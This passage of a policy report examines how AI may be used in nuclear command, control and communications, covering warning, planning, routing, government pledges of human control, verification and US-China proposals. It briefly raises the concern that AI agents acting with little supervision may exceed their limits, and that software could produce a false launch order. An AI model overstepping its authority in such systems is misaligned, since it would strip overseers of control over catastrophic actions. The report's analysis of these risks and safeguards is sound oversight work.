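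The United States may not always be able to rely on its submarines. McGuire worries that AI will become good enough at finding faint signals in satellite and undersea data to locate them, and says planners cannot count on them staying hidden for even the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think AI is close to doing this. If McGuire is right, the argument for speed would be stronger for the United States too, but an American president would still need reliable warning and a threat the enemy could understand.

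## Which parts of nuclear command may use AI, and is a human in the loop enough?

US Strategic Command says it will not let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but it wants to use AI in much of the work surrounding a launch decision. According to its 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, AI will "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and remain subordinate to people. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI.

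Experts disagree about how much AI is already used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into these systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, describes AI as already part of some of them. The two probably define AI differently. Mishra and Reiner, for instance, count the rule-based software that processes missile warnings, while Shanahan is mostly concerned with newer systems that learn.

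### Maintenance and communications

Predicting equipment breakdowns is the least disputed use of AI in nuclear command. Software can learn from past failures which parts are likely to break, so that technicians replace them first. Space Force Colonel Ryan Rose proposed this for nuclear command, control and communications at a 2025 conference, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). A false prediction wastes a spare part, while a missed failure may leave a radio dead. A dead radio matters less if a backup works, so the risk grows if the software overlooks the same fault in every backup.

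The agency that maintains American warheads also uses AI to model how they age. The main danger of this use is a leak of secret weapons data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*.

Using AI in communications would bring it closer to the launch itself. Major General Ty Neuman, who directs planning at the Air Force's nuclear command, wants AI to find the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the forces. He argued that in a war, signals would travel in a hundred directions, and an operator could not tell which paths an enemy had compromised. A routing error could delay or lose the order.

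AI would be more useful as an addition to duplicate communication routes than as a replacement for them. Suppose an order can travel by three routes, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in 1,000 attempts. Software that picks the best route might reduce the failure rate to 2%, but an order sent by that route alone would still fail 20 times as often as one sent by all three.

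### Sorting intelligence and assessing an attack

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that without AI, terabytes of data would "hit the floor" unused. Software can search satellite images and intercepted signals for changes that analysts would miss. This use of AI is hard to keep separate from nuclear command because ordinary intelligence systems also inform nuclear decisions. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they see.

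Suppose the odds that an enemy is preparing a nuclear attack are 1 to 1,000, and a president then receives reports of preparations from three agencies. Each report is ten times as likely to appear if the preparations are real as if they are not. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,000, and the chance of a real threat rises to 50%. If all three agencies relied on one AI system's reading of the same photograph, the president would see the same three reports, but the odds would rise only tenfold, to a chance of about 1%.

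In 2025 Shanahan judged language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. He also wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Models have improved since 2025, but a president would still need to know whether three reports came from one source.

Attack assessment leaves less time to find such a connection. Faster processing of sensor data could give leaders more time, which the Federation of American Scientists counts as a possible stabilising effect, but it would also make false alarms arrive sooner. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) also finds that many of the risks and benefits are closely linked.

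Su and colleagues write that states feel pressure to automate further because they fear missing a fast or stealthy strike. They also cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese security scholar, who worries that people would doubt an opaque system's decisions in an emergency. Officers might then ignore a correct warning, which is the opposite of automation bias.

### Preparing the president's options

Cotton also wants AI to speed up planning, so that if a president asked for a new option, he could return with several in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Faster staff work could give the president more time to think, as long as nobody uses the saved time to demand an earlier decision. But an error could put an outdated target into the plan, as apparently happened with the school in Minab, or leave out a better option.

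Even accurate options can influence a leader. Slovic and Lin report a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran. Respondents could continue the war, which the United States would win, or end it sooner by striking a city with a nuclear weapon, with no further American troop deaths. Each person first saw one of two nuclear options, then both together.

| Nuclear options shown | Support for killing 100,000 civilians | Support for killing 2 million civilians | Support for any nuclear strike |
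| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller strike only | 31.6% | Not offered | 31.6% |
| Larger strike only | Not offered | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| Both | About 35% | 5.1% | 40% |

People barely distinguished between a strike that would kill 100,000 and one that would kill 2 million until they could compare the two. The larger strike then became very unpopular, but total support for nuclear use rose. Slovic and Lin think the larger strike made the smaller one look better. The respondents were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, and a president would have advisers. Still, software that quickly adds several nuclear options to a list could make using one seem more reasonable, even if every casualty estimate is correct.

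A speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting also defended slowness, because delays give diplomats time to talk to the other side. This is a good argument against speeding up a limited conflict in which nobody has yet used nuclear weapons. It is weaker if missiles will arrive in 15 minutes, though the president then already has prepared options and may not need AI to write new ones.

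### The decision and its execution

American commanders publicly rule out letting AI make the launch decision. Cotton said that Strategic Command would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force officer responsible for nuclear policy, said in 2025 that the president would always make the decision. The Federation of American Scientists also wants AI companies to refuse to let their systems hold launch authority. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an automatic mode falls outside this consensus.

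After the decision, AI could help route the order, track which forces are ready and check that units have received their instructions. An error could stop a valid order or, much worse, produce a false one. Shanahan is particularly concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. He expects that enforcing limits on what they do will be much harder than directing them towards a task.

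*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. The Air Force's software rules already impose a similar safeguard by requiring a launch signal to begin with a deliberate human action.

Strategic Command's promise covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. If a machine detected a false warning after the president had ordered a launch, it could alert someone but apparently could not cancel the order by itself.

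### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have affirmed human control in some form. The Arms Control Association has collected their statements, which affirm human control over different parts of the process.

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France made the broadest early commitment, promising human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that the document did not mention AI. The State Department later put similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version left out nuclear weapons.

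In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement did not cover the warnings that inform a leader or the orders that follow. It was not a formal agreement, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Two months earlier in Seoul, China had declined to sign a broader text that 60 of the about 100 countries at the meeting adopted, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed that text.

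Congress wrote a related principle into section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, which says that AI "should not compromise" the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This principle covers how those decisions are carried out but not the advice behind them, so a system could write the president's entire briefing without breaching it, provided people still carried out the order.

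| Commitment | Warning and advice | Decision | Execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Critical actions | Yes | Critical actions |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| US section 1638 | Not mentioned | Assumes the president decides | Yes |
| China's arms-control paper, 2025 | Unclear | People take "ultimate responsibility" | Weapons stay under human control |
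| India's statement, 2026 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Pakistan's statement to the UN | Not mentioned | "Meaningful human control" | Not mentioned |

Britain has separately promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems. This promise rules out automated launch but leaves largely open how far software may influence the prime minister.

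Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control," "predictability" and "explainability" into international agreements because the terms have no clear definition in international law. Russia is right that the terms are vague, but the answer could be to define them. In its own statement, Russia says only that human control over weapons with AI is an important constraint, and lists several ways to exercise it.

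The nuclear powers had another chance to clarify their positions in 2026, at the five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia promised in its national report that human judgement would play a "decisive role" in nuclear matters. France referred back to the 2022 commitment in its report. The United States promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions.

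The American report omitted the older phrase "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association reads the report as reaffirming existing policy, and that may be all the Pentagon intended. But the older wording required a person to take part in each critical action, while the new wording might allow one officer to relay an assessment that machines had produced from start to finish. The conference ended without an agreed outcome, so it did not settle the question.

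On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Its central demand, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), is for human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This covers warning and communications as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons.

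An earlier committee vote on 6 November had been 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against the text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. No nuclear power supported the resolution, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). A state can consistently promise that a human will decide and still oppose this text, because the resolution calls for control over the whole system. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

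In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but no nuclear power attended their conference, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it easy to disavow automated launch but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

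### What can a person add to a machine's summary?

Herbert Lin, an expert on technology and security, asks what "in the loop" means if the president knows only what an AI puts on a screen. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, his slides for a 2025 conference, Lin (2025) includes the launch decision in the loop but asks whether the phrase should also cover the assessment of warnings.

Suppose software reports an attack and a president must decide whether to launch. If the president knows only what the report says, and false reports look exactly like true ones, the president will order launches at the same rate for both. Rejecting half of the reports would halve the number of mistaken launches, but it would also halve the number of responses to real attacks, which is no better than deciding by coin toss.

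Like the officers who review target lists, a president can improve on the software's judgment only with information the software lacks. For example, the president may know that relations with the supposed attacker are calm, or may have time to call its leader. Officers at the warning centres can do more if they have direct access to sensor data, as they did in 1979 and 1980. A rule that requires a person only at the final decision therefore puts that person where there is the least time to check anything.

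More checking would not solve every problem. Slovic and Lin imagine an AI that correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving and a worried official who interprets the movement as possible military preparations. The AI's report is accurate but still adds to the pressure. Kimball also warns that commanders may receive a list of responses that leaves out more creative, human-centred solutions.

Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions whether human control is meaningful when events move so fast that people must rely on AI to keep up. TWZ reported that American officers at a 2025 conference said humans must be "in or at least on the loop". Requiring a human only on the loop would considerably weaken the promise of human control.

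The human-in-the-loop principle is still worth keeping because it rules out an automatic launch and makes a person responsible for the decision. Kimball calls it necessary but insufficient. To also protect against a mistaken decision, it would have to require independent checks at the warning stage by people with enough time and data to reject the machine's assessment.

### Can states check one another's software?

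Even a precise promise would be difficult to verify. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) includes recognising this difficulty among five principles for using AI in nuclear forces. An inspector might examine a command center's software without learning what its operators will install the next day. Governments are also unlikely to allow the inspection, for the same reason they would keep an automated launch system's source code secret.

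Counting missiles is easier, but politics can prevent even that. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Some promises need less verification because leaders have their own reasons to keep them. Few presidents would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them, so most governments give up little by promising to keep that decision in human hands, though a leader who fears a sudden attack on the capital may think differently. A promise to keep AI out of attack assessment would be harder to keep, because each side would suspect the other of secretly using AI to gain speed and would have a reason to do the same.

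Perry World House is more optimistic about agreements on the technology, arguing that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to remain useful for years, even though the models are improving rapidly. Companies also publish some of their testing standards, which governments could refer to without revealing secret programmes. These standards could help states agree on good practice, but they would not show whether a rival followed it in a closed command post.

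### Reviews and limits for each function

A government can make its own system safer without verifying anyone else's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used accidentally, inadvertently or without authorisation. It wants the reviews to cover AI in targeting and intelligence as well as in formal command systems. It also warns that reviewers can no longer assume that every technology behaves as designed or that testers can validate it adequately.

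Reviewers could trace each warning back to its sensors and check whether a single program influences several reports that appear independent. They could also disconnect the AI during an exercise to see whether officers can still do the work. But a review is useful only if governments pay for the changes it recommends. Before the false alarm of 1979, NORAD asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money.

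The Federation of American Scientists proposes a common method of assessing AI across nuclear work, with stricter oversight where failure could lead to escalation. Tests would include tired and distracted operators and attempts to deceive the software. The federation also wants the Pentagon's AI office and DARPA to join the council that oversees American nuclear weapons, which lacks members who specialise in AI.

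The method could set different limits on error for different functions. Let R be the extra yearly risk of a mistaken launch that officials will accept from one tool, N the number of assessments it makes each year, and c the chance that an error leads to a launch. When the risks are small, the highest acceptable error rate is about

R / (N × c)

The figures in this example are invented. R is one in 100,000 for both tools.

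| | Maintenance software | Attack-assessment software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessments a year | 10,000 | 100 |
| Chance that an error leads to a mistaken launch | One in a billion | One in 1,000 |
| Highest acceptable error rate | 100% | 0.01% |

The maintenance software would still have to be accurate enough to be useful, but the risk of a mistaken launch would not limit how often it could be wrong. By the rule of three, the attack-assessment software would have to pass about 30,000 representative tests without an error, equivalent to 300 years of alarms at the assumed rate.

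Nobody knows the value of c, so such limits are better for deciding which uses need the most scrutiny than for certifying a system as safe. They would also fail if staff began using a tool for something other than its approved purpose. For example, a program approved for sorting photographs might gradually become the main source for attack assessments. The Federation of American Scientists calls this function creep and recommends rules to prevent it.

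Kimball would require nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI, with independent audits of their safeguards. He also wants them to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That change would most directly reduce a leader's dependence on a machine's summary, because it would give people more time to find other information, but it is harder for a state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike.

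### A firmer agreement between the United States and China

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) includes proposals from two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and banning autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

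Jiang also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that neither can use the term to justify a different level of autonomy. They would also need a shared definition of NC3. Su and colleagues report that in China, NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition covers a broader infrastructure for warning, planning and decisions.

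Sisson's limit on cyberattacks would go beyond the 2024 statement without requiring either country to reveal its own nuclear software. But if both countries promise that only a human can order such an attack, the victim of an attack caused by a malfunction may be more likely to think it was deliberate. The country responsible would need a quick way to explain what had happened.

Jiang proposes a military hotline for this purpose. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, doubts that such lines work. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023, and she says officers may need days to get the leadership to approve a response. A hotline might help explain a cyber incident discovered over a weekend, but it could not be the main protection against a mistaken launch within 15 minutes.

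The governments have agreed on less than the experts proposed. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that they decided to start an official dialogue on AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. At the Washington summit that September, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese account said that AI "must be kept under human control" and did not limit this to nuclear weapons.

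Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them. She compares them to the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used during the Cold War to reduce misunderstandings. The next exchange was due by November, but neither government appears to have announced its outcome by early December.

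CNAS (2026) urged Trump in May to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and let specialists from both countries discuss AI in nuclear operations. Those specialists could start by agreeing on which assessments a person must check before a warning reaches a leader. Any agreement they reached would not bind Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system.
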